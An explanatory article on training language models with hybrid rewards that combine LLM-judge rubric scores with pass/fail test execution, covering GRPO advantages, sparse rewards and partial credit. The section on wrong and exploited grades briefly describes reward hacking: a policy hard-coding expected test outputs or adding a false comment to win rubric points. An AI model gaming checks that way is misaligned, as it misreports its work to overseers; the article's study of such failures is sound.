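# Hybrid Rewards: Combining Rubric Scores from a Language-Model Judge with Pass/Fail Execution Feedback

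## Background: two kinds of reward for training language models

A hybrid reward is a training signal for a language model that combines two scores for the same piece of work. One comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite, which the work passes or fails. The other comes from a second language model, which grades the work against a written list of criteria. The combination is of most interest on tasks that the model in training almost never completes, because it can learn little from pass/fail results that are nearly all fails.

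Both scores are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than by copying worked examples. A language model goes through this stage after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions from sample answers. The trainer gives the model a task, samples several attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This doesn't require anyone to write a correct solution, but it does require a score that tracks success over many thousands of attempts, which is often harder to produce.

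### From scores to updates

The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, anything from a single answer to a long sequence of commands and the computer's responses. A *group* is the set of rollouts, often eight or sixteen, that the policy produces for the same task. The *advantage* of a rollout measures how much better or worse it scored than its group.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the update as a product of two factors. The first is the direction in parameter space that would make a given output more probable. The second is a number for how good the output was, usually the advantage. A positive advantage moves the model in that direction, a negative one moves it in the opposite direction, and the size of the advantage scales the step.

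The most common recipe for computing advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice relied on a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

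$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. (Full GRPO also limits how far one update can go and penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither changes the advantage.)

If one of four rollouts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The pass therefore has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing by $G$. Software that divides by $G-1$ instead gets 1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-update rules, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. It also describes a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In such a group,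 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A close relative skips the division. The leave-one-out method compares each rollout with the average of the *others*:

$$A_i^{\text{LOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

For the same four rollouts, this gives 1 for the pass and −0.33 for each failure. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models and credited it to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. They treated the whole answer as a single action because the reward arrives only once the answer is complete. Leaving each rollout's reward out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. In practice the change is small, because subtracting the ordinary group mean gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant factor that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

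The division by $\sigma$ does change the training. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update on a task equals $\sigma$ times the contrast between the passing and the failing rollouts. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight with a single pass, $\sigma$ is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split, so that task gets about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO and about 44% without the division. Lambert, writing from the practitioner's side, likewise notes that dropping $\sigma$ removes a known bias but gives less weight to tasks where only one attempt found the answer.

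### Execution rewards and rubric rewards

An *execution reward* is 1 if the result passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the check may compare a final answer with the known one. For software, it usually means compiling the program and running its tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, groups such rewards with other tool-based signals. The defining property of these signals is that they do not depend on any model, so the same program gets the same result every time. The survey contrasts them with learned evaluators, whose scores can drift as the models behind them change.

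A *rubric*, a term borrowed from education, is a written list of criteria for grading an attempt. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say that a rubric for language models should state its criteria in plain language, organize them explicitly, split them into independent units, and let different graders check each unit and reach the same verdict. The grader is normally a *judge*, a language model prompted to apply the rubric, and the *rubric reward* is the number computed from its grades. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items for every training question. One version of their reward was the weighted share of items satisfied. They point out that an execution reward is formally a rubric with a single criterion. The practical difference is that a program checks that criterion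 by running something, whereas a judge grades by reading.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of meetings, each with a start and an end time, and merges those that overlap. The execution reward is 1 only if every test passes. An illustrative rubric gives 3 points for sorting the meetings by start time, 4 for merging overlapping neighbours, 2 for joining meetings that touch end to start, and 1 for handling an empty list. Four attempts, all of which handle the empty list, might come out like this:

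| Attempt | What the code does | Execution reward | Rubric reward | GRPO advantage, execution | GRPO advantage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meets all four criteria | 1 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.18 |
| B | Sorts and merges, but leaves touching meetings apart | 0 | 0.8 | −0.58 | 0.59 |
| C | Merges neighbours without sorting first | 0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| D | Returns the list unchanged | 0 | 0.1 | −0.58 | −1.47 |

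The execution reward treats B's near miss the same as D's non-attempt, while the rubric scores B higher. The rubric also gives B a positive advantage, so training on the rubric alone would make a program that fails its tests more likely. This is useful if B is a step toward A, but harmful if the policy keeps producing programs like B instead of improving. The judge also only reads the code, so if it missed a typo that crashed B on every input, it would still award 0.8.

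### Sparse and dense

The older meaning of "sparse reward" concerns timing within one attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an outcome reward, which arrives only at the end of a rollout, from a process reward, which arrives at the end of each reasoning step. For hybrid rewards, how finely the score separates the attempts in a group matters at least as much. In this sense, a rubric score is dense even if it arrives only at the end, while a pass/fail result is sparse because it can divide the group into at most two sets.

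In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) note that GRPO compares each output's score only with the mean of its group, so the model learns only when scores within a group differ. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries, in groups of eight rewrites. In their example, a pass/fail reward for placing the right document in the top three gives zero to a rewrite that places it seventh, the same score as a rewrite that finds nothing. Scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under the pass/fail reward, compared with 44% under a blend of a graded retrieval measure and a four-item rubric. Retrieval improved by up to 6%.

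However, in more than half of the groups, every attempt still received the same score under the dense reward. Under the binary reward, only about 18% of groups failed on every attempt, so if both figures describe the same stage of training, most of the uninformative groups succeeded on every attempt. The experiment is good evidence that fine-grained scores give GRPO more signal to learn from, but weaker evidence about their effect on very hard tasks.

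Execution rewards can also be dense. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer's command line, started with a pass/fail reward. Many tasks were too hard for the agent, and attempts that met some of a task's requirements scored zero, the same as attempts that met none. *T1* then switched to a denser execution reward that counts how many of a task's individual checks an attempt satisfies. This requires tasks with enough separate checks to count, and *T1* found that the tasks in another training collection, TMax-15k, did not have enough.

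A dense score can also separate attempts that do not really differ. GRPO rescales the rewards in every group to the same spread, so rubric rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (ignoring the small constant in the denominator). If the extra hundredth is noise in the judge's grading, it gets as much weight in the policy update as a real difference between passing and failing.

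### Wrong grades and exploited grades

A grader's *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect attempts that it accepts, and its *false negative rate* is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Computing these rates for a graded score requires choosing a threshold above which an attempt counts as accepted.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems, which earlier researchers had picked because their answers are awkward to check. The strictest rule-based checker accepted only 0.3% of the wrong answers but rejected about 90% of the right ones, mostly because of their format. A learned reward model, which outputs a continuous score, rejected only about 8% of right answers at a lenient threshold but accepted 46% of wrong ones. With a higher threshold, it accepted 18% of wrong answers and rejected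 38% of right ones. The best rule-based checker did better on both counts, accepting no wrong answers and rejecting about 32% of right ones, so part of the apparent trade-off came from a badly written checker. These numbers do not carry over directly to judges that use rubrics, which work differently from reward models, or to problems whose answers are easier to check.

Errors matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the policy changes in response to them. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. In the meetings example, a policy with access to the tests could write code that returns the expected outputs for only those inputs. To exploit the rubric, it could add a comment saying that touching meetings are joined, and a careless judge might give the points. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers still trust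 checkable rewards more because a fixed rule offers less to exploit than a neural grader, and because judges have known weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How the two signals came together

The first widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then optimized the policy against it. The method became famous when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Lambert calls such a reward a proxy at best, and one that training can over-optimize. During 2024 developers turned to rewards that a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In early 2025 DeepSeek-R1 showed that such training could elicit long step-by-step reasoning without any worked examples of it. Mathematics and code benefited most because their results are easy to check. Meanwhile, rubrics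 had spread as a way of evaluating open-ended answers. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, uses 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics into a training reward for medicine and science in July 2025, and many variants followed within a year. Researchers soon began to combine different kinds of reward. Tao and colleagues joined a rule-based checker to a learned reward model in October 2025, and by 2026 Bansal and colleagues were blending an automatic measure with a rubric.

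Combining the two rewards can help because each is useful where the other is weak. An execution reward is hard to game, but it gives zero to nearly every attempt at a task the policy almost never completes. A rubric reward can still rank those attempts, though the ranking may be wrong from the start or become wrong as the policy learns what the judge rewards. Masud and colleagues advise keeping execution as the primary reward wherever tests exist and using other signals only to shape it. That leaves open how to combine the signals, and simply adding them is risky: training became unstable when Tao and colleagues blended their two signals naively.

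## Why execution feedback teaches little when success is rare

With an execution reward, GRPO needs both passes and failures in a group to learn from it. On a task that the policy almost never completes, most groups contain only failures. Developers have tried several remedies that don't need a judge. Most involve searching harder for the rare successes or making them less rare. Another, the closest to a rubric, gives partial credit for each test passed. Its mixed results are a reason for caution about dense rewards in general.

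### How often a whole group fails

If a rollout passes with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. For $N$ independent rollouts of the same task,

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate per rollout | All-fail groups, N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

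Larger groups help, but slowly. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one pass, the trainer needs 230 rollouts at a 1% success rate and about 2,300 at 0.1%. If the policy cannot solve the task at all, no number of rollouts is enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems at or near this point the "dead zone".

Real training sets mix easy and hard tasks, so the overall share of all-fail groups is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over the tasks, as *I-SDPO* (2026) notes. Because the formula is convex in $p$, that average is at least as high as the formula's value at the average success rate. For example, if half the tasks are impossible and the policy solves each of the others 10% of the time, the average success rate is 5%, and 59% of groups of sixteen fail completely. If the policy solved every task 5% of the time, 44% would.

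Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the starting model for *Orchard*, their framework for training agents, on the Python part of SWE-rebench V2, a collection of real software issues with tests. The model solved 22.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 27.9% with three. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 53% with three attempts. Instead, its successes were concentrated on the same minority of tasks, and it failed all three attempts on 72% of the full set.

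The attempts in an all-fail group can go wrong in different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group of eight attempts at a problem, in which the model could run code. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three each used all eight turns and settled on a program with a flawed algorithm. A teacher would give different advice on these attempts, but all eight have an advantage of zero.

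A single pass changes the picture. In a group of $G$ rollouts with one pass, the mean is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which gives

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

When only one rollout in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure −0.38. In a group of sixteen, the advantages are 3.87 and −0.26. The leave-one-out method gives a lone pass an advantage of 1 at any group size. Under GRPO, the update therefore pushes harder toward a success the rarer it is within its group. With a lone pass, everything the policy learns to do more often on that task comes from that one rollout.

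*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints of models in training and found that those with more all-fail problems performed worse (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation doesn't show how much the lost signal hurts performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

### Remedies that need no judge

The most common remedy, called dynamic sampling, is to replace uniform groups with groups that contain both passes and failures. *EP-GRPO* (2026) credits the method to DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses a version of it to train a model to write database queries. For every group that a training step needs, the trainer draws 12 candidate tasks and generates 16 attempts at each. It runs the resulting queries, keeps groups whose attempts earned different rewards, and leaves a slot empty if it runs out of them. Filtering before the update avoids heavy computation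 on uniform groups, but the trainer still has to generate 192 attempts per slot.

At a 1% success rate, about 15% of groups of sixteen contain a pass, so 12 candidates yield nearly two usable groups on average. At 0.1%, they yield about 0.2 usable groups, and roughly four out of five slots stay empty. This much sampling may be tolerable for short database queries, but it is much harder to accept for a software agent, because each attempt can involve dozens of commands and a full run of the tests.

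*AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that on its hardest visual Sudoku puzzles, all eight attempts failed in 99.7% of groups, so the rewards within each of those groups were identical. A trainer that discards such groups must generate about 2,700 attempts for each group it can use. Discarding them improves the average quality of a batch but cannot add successes that the policy did not generate.

Developers can also choose tasks beforehand. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that a task with a success rate between 20% and 80% produces a mixed group at least 83% of the time. The 83% figure corresponds to groups of eight. Peng and colleagues ran their starting model eight times on each candidate task and kept the roughly 2,000 tasks that it solved at least once but no more than half the time.

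This avoids wasting training on hopeless tasks, but eight attempts are too few to distinguish a hopeless task from a very hard one. By the same arithmetic as before, the filter removes a task with a 5% success rate 66% of the time, and one with a 1% success rate 92% of the time. The method therefore mostly avoids tasks where success is rare instead of helping the policy learn from them. Some of those tasks might become solvable as the policy improves, but finding out requires testing them again.

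Peng and colleagues combine the selection with a method they call Balanced Adaptive Rollout, which tries to build a group with roughly equal numbers of passes and failures. It works as follows:

1. The trainer generates a batch of rollouts for one task and sorts them into passes and failures, setting aside any that broke off early.
2. It tries to pick 8 rollouts of which between 37.5% and 62.5% passed, meaning three, four or five, with four as the ideal. Among passes and among failures, it prefers shorter rollouts.
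3. If it cannot, it generates another batch, up to a maximum of 16 rollouts.
4. If the full 16 still don't allow a balanced group, it takes the most even mix available.

In the reported settings, the batch size is also 16, so the first batch uses the whole budget and there is never a chance to stop early. Each task takes 16 rollouts, and the update uses 8 of them.

The method suits tasks that the policy solves fairly often. At a 25% success rate, about 80% of batches of 16 rollouts contain the three passes that a balanced group requires. At a 5% success rate, only about 4% of batches do, and at 1%, about one in 2,000. When success is this rare, the trainer usually has to use a group with one pass and seven failures, or with eight failures. At a 1% success rate, generating 16 rollouts instead of eight raises the chance of finding a pass from 8% to 15%, but an ordinary group of 16 would do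 the same.

With this sampling, reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 61.4% to 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. This is the gain from the whole training stage, including the choice of tasks, so it doesn't show how much the balancing contributed. Another of their runs went without the balancing and added token-by-token guidance from a larger model, and it reached 69.3%. (They also tried a rubric reward, partly because outcome rewards are silent when a whole group fails.)

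Using much larger groups takes more compute, and *SALT* (2026) found that the extra rollouts become increasingly redundant. As group size rose from 2 to 256, the number of effectively independent gradient directions grew much more slowly than the number of rollouts.

A more promising approach is to make the tasks easier at first. *AdaC-GRPO* trained on two easier sets of puzzles before moving to the hardest set. This reduced the share of uniform groups on the hardest set from 99.7% to 54.7%, and some of the remaining uniform groups were now complete successes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the policy partway through a known solution and adjusts how much it reveals to reach a target success rate. Unlike filtering, both methods create successes where there were almost none. But they require a series of easier tasks or a worked solution, and many real tasks have neither.

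### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

The denser execution reward in *T1* is a form of partial credit. For programming problems, a common version is the *pass-rate reward*, the share of tests that a program passes. If the only problem were a shortage of distinct scores, the pass-rate reward should help a great deal.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 competitive-programming problems, once with the binary reward and once with the pass rate, and kept all other settings the same. They used GRPO for all three models and also trained one with the leave-one-out method. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. They then tested the models on 403 other problems. In the table, pass@1 is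 the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, leave-one-out | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
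| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1 except on Qwen3-4B, where it was 2.2 points worse. It was worse on pass@16 in all four comparisons, by about two points. In the first row, this means 224 test problems solved instead of 231, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A small loss is plausible because all four differences are in the same direction, but it is safer to conclude that there was no gain.

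The training problems are stronger evidence, because partial credit was meant to help the model solve tasks that it could not learn from the binary reward. The DeepSeek model trained with GRPO learned to solve almost the same set of problems with either reward. It solved 2,650 problems at least once under both rewards and failed on 774 under both. It solved another 52 only with the binary reward and 45 only with the pass rate.

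Partial credit sped up early training under GRPO, though less so with the leave-one-out method. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the differences between partly correct programs when full passes are scarce. They tried to keep this early gain by using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. This two-stage version finished at 40.6% on pass@1 and 57.8% on pass@16, almost the same as the binary reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either (40.4% and 55.3%).

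A lack of density cannot explain these results. Among groups in which rewards differed at all, 77.5% had three or more distinct values. So Li and colleagues looked at where the updates were pushing the model. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and collected 392 tasks on which no rollout in the group passed every test, but for which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had found a correct solution $y^*$. For each task they applied one small update based on the failed rollouts $y_i$ and measured whether it made the correct solution more likely:

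$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ writes program $y$ for task $x$, and $\eta$ is a small step size. For a small enough step,

$$\Delta \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \right\rangle.$$

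Each failed program contributes to the change in the correct solution's probability. Its contribution is its advantage multiplied by a measure of how much raising that program's probability also raises the correct solution's. These contributions add up to an increase if the high-scoring failures resemble the correct solution and the low-scoring ones don't, but they cancel if the scores are poorly related to that resemblance.

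They mostly cancelled. $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero, so the updates did almost nothing to bring the correct solution closer. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct solution to each group, with a reward of 1, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under both reward schemes. Part of that increase was expected, because the added program closely resembles the one the probe measures. The probe also measures progress toward only one solution, so it could miss progress toward a different correct algorithm. Still, its result fits the training runs, in which the policy did not learn to solve any additional problems.

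One task shows how the cancellation can happen. The program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers into a single enormous integer and divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Another attempt took a more useful approach but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The first attempt therefore received a higher reward based on pass rate, even though its approach was a dead end and the second attempt needed only a small repair.

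To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with the correct solution. It labelled some as nearly correct and others as fundamentally off track, for example because they used the wrong algorithm or were too slow. In 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4%), at least one off-track program had a positive advantage while at least one nearly correct program had a negative one.

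That percentage depends heavily on the judge and its prompt. It fell to 41.9% when the prompt left out each program's pass rate, and to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. A related measure varied less. The best off-track program passed more tests than the best near miss in 29% to 37% of tasks with both kinds of failure, depending on the judge and prompt. So conflicting updates are common, but it is unclear whether they affect a fifth of these tasks or more than half.

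The study covers only small models and self-contained Python problems, and the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each reward. Within that range, it is strong evidence that more distinct scores are not enough. The scores also have to rank failures by how useful they are as steps toward a full solution.

### When partial credit does help

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, report gains from partial credit, but only after changing how they count it. Their starting point is that most tests in a typical suite are easy. For 53% of the problems in their dataset, more than 90% of the tests had a pass rate above 0.8 across the model's attempts before training. In a suite with 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.90, while one that passes both hard tests but fails three easy ones scores 0.85. Counting every test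 equally ranks the second program lower, even though it has solved the part that the policy most needs to learn.

Their method, VeRPO, gives each test $j$ a weight based on $\rho_j$, the share of attempts in the group that pass it:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}.$$

The numerator gives less weight to tests that most attempts pass, and $\alpha$ controls how much less. In the denominator, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests in the suite have a similar pass rate, which prevents a large group of easy tests from dominating the score just because there are many of them. The small constant $\delta$ is there for stability. VeRPO adds two advantages, one computed from this weighted score and the other from whether the program passes the full suite.

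They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model that could revise each program up to three times after seeing the test results. These are the pass@1 scores on problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site:

| Training reward | Pass@1 on Codeforces |
|---|---|
| Binary reward with GRPO | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's full-pass term alone | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate plus full-pass term | 35.8% |
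| Weighted partial credit alone | 37.6% |
| Weighted partial credit plus full-pass term | 40.4% |

Partial credit accounts for only part of the headline 8.8-point gain. VeRPO's full-pass term alone, which also favours solutions that need fewer revisions, gains about 3 points over ordinary GRPO. Adding the raw pass rate gains only 1 more point, while adding a weighted pass rate instead gains nearly 6. Codeforces showed the largest improvement; the average gain across six benchmarks was 3.1 points with revisions and 1.3 without. The setting without revisions is closer to what Li and colleagues studied.

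The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the raw pass rate gave many more groups a signal but did not improve the final model. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, but their weighting did not correct for the number of similar tests and had no separate term for a full pass. Wang and colleagues included both, and their ablations suggest that both mattered. With the binary reward, 60–70% of their groups had identical scores, while VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of training.

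Even well-weighted partial credit helps only if some attempts pass a test that others fail. A test that every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't affect the advantages. Partial credit therefore cannot distinguish between eight programs that all crash on startup, or eight agents that all leave the same feature broken.

Another option is to score the code without running it. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Execution* with DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model that writes a program by gradually refining a masked draft. On hard tasks, the model's execution reward stayed close to zero throughout training. Replacing that reward with a score from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, raised accuracy from 53.9% to 67.1% on the fairly easy HumanEval benchmark, but only from 14.9% to 15.5% on the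 harder LiveCodeBench.

A policy trained with a reward that checked only whether the output contained extractable code scored 65.2% on HumanEval, so the large gain there is less impressive than it looks. A reward for valid syntax halved the LiveCodeBench score, to 7.3%. Tidy code is easy to measure and often works, but a policy can get better at writing either tidy code or working code without getting better at the other.

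### What a pass hides

So far a pass has counted as the trustworthy part of the signal. For long agent tasks, that is only mostly true. (An execution check can also err in the other direction and reject correct work.)

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, examined how software agents reached passing solutions. They collected attempts by eight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and labelled each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or organizing. For each task, they merged several passing attempts into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored every attempt on how well it matched a map built from other attempts and whether its steps came in a sensible order.

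Of 1,136 passing attempts, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to count as "lucky passes". They fell into five groups:

| Type of lucky pass | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent repeated similar edits until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The tests did not cover the part that was missing |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick change and never checked it |
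| Unusual but valid | 15 | The agent took a legitimate route that the map did not include |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered for a long time before succeeding |

The 10.7% depends on the researchers' cutoff, which they based on the score that best separated passes from failures in an earlier set of attempts. It also includes the 15 unusual but valid solutions, which were not really lucky. Without them, the share is 9.4%. The incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passes, are the most serious for training because their execution reward is wrong. The share of passes counted as lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

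These figures probably don't describe the hardest tasks. The method needs at least five passing attempts to build its map, and 13 of the original 60 tasks did not have enough. On those tasks, a training group would most often contain a single pass. If that pass is lucky, its large advantage also reinforces all the blind retries. Sahoo and colleagues did not train any models, so we don't know how much damage this does, but the risk is greatest when a group has no other passes to outweigh a bad one.

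The failures were just as varied. Of the 679 failing attempts, 54.9% stayed fairly close to a known route, often with what looked like a local mistake in an otherwise reasonable approach. The rest strayed further, but all 679 get an execution reward of zero.

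## How a judge's grades become a reward

Before a judge can rank a group of failed attempts, someone has to write the criteria, choose what the judge reads, and decide how to combine its grades into a single number, since GRPO uses one reward per rollout. Each of these decisions can change which attempt ranks highest.

### Writing the criteria

Suppose a software library downloads files and gives up at the first error. A user asks for a change: when the server is temporarily unavailable, the library should try again, waiting longer each time, up to a limit that already exists in its settings. An illustrative rubric might be:

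| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Repeats the request when the server is temporarily unavailable | 3 |
| Stops at the limit and raises the library's own `DownloadError` | 3 |
| Waits longer before each new attempt | 2 |
| Adds a test for the new behaviour | 1 |

The name `DownloadError` appears in the library's code but not in the user's request. A rubric writer who sees only the request can miss such details. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) addresses this by having an agent explore the repository before writing the rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) does the same, but also requires that any correct implementation be able to satisfy every criterion and gives extras such as tests the lowest weight.

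In medicine and science, the knowledge a rubric writer lacks is usually the right answer. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, and the rubric makes that figure an essential criterion. A model writing the rubric without the reference answer could easily have required 780 mEq.

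Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others. In every run the judge gave each answer one overall rating, and only the guidance it received changed:

| What guided the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
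| A rubric by a model that had no reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model that had the reference | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones led to scores too close to tell apart. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer raised the score by about four points. Rubrics written without one did no better than showing the judge the reference answer. Using a larger model to write the rubrics did not make up the difference. Without references, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and those from a 72-billion-parameter one led to 32.7%.

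*RubricBench* (2026) found a similar gap when judges chose between pairs of answers. The judges agreed with people less often when they used their own rubrics than when they used human-written ones, and extra computation did not close the gap. This can be a problem for very hard tasks, which may have no reference to write a rubric from unless someone has already solved them.

### What the judge reads

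The judge in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* reads the problem statement, the proposed code changes and the text of the criteria. It does not see the criteria's weights, so they cannot influence its verdicts.

The judge can also be given information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), one model turned roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered each question 32 times without the passage. A smaller judge then used the passage to grade the answers, and could give partial credit on each criterion. This setup lets the judge catch unsupported claims and prevents the policy from copying the passage.

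On new questions, the rubric reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Supervised training on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. But the judge that supplied the training reward also graded this test, so some of the rise could come from the model learning that judge's preferences.

Tests with answer keys are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the MATH benchmark. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model did no better than guessing, and part of the GPQA gain may come from giving answers in the expected format. Bhattarai and colleagues report a single run and no comparison with a judge that lacks the hidden passage, so the passage's contribution is unknown.

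### From grades to one number

The standard rule is a weighted average. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge says that the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a patch for the download library repeats the request, waits longer each time and includes a test, but raises a generic error at the limit. The grades are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the rubric reward is (3 + 0 + 2 + 1)/9, or 0.67. If the library's tests require `DownloadError`, the execution reward is 0.

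Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and give a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but the rating doesn't show which criteria lowered the score.

In the main experiments, with about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, the single rating worked best overall. It improved the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond, relative to training with a judge that gave a rating without a rubric. The weighted average came second, and one generic rubric for every prompt did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the smaller gain on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, is more reliable.

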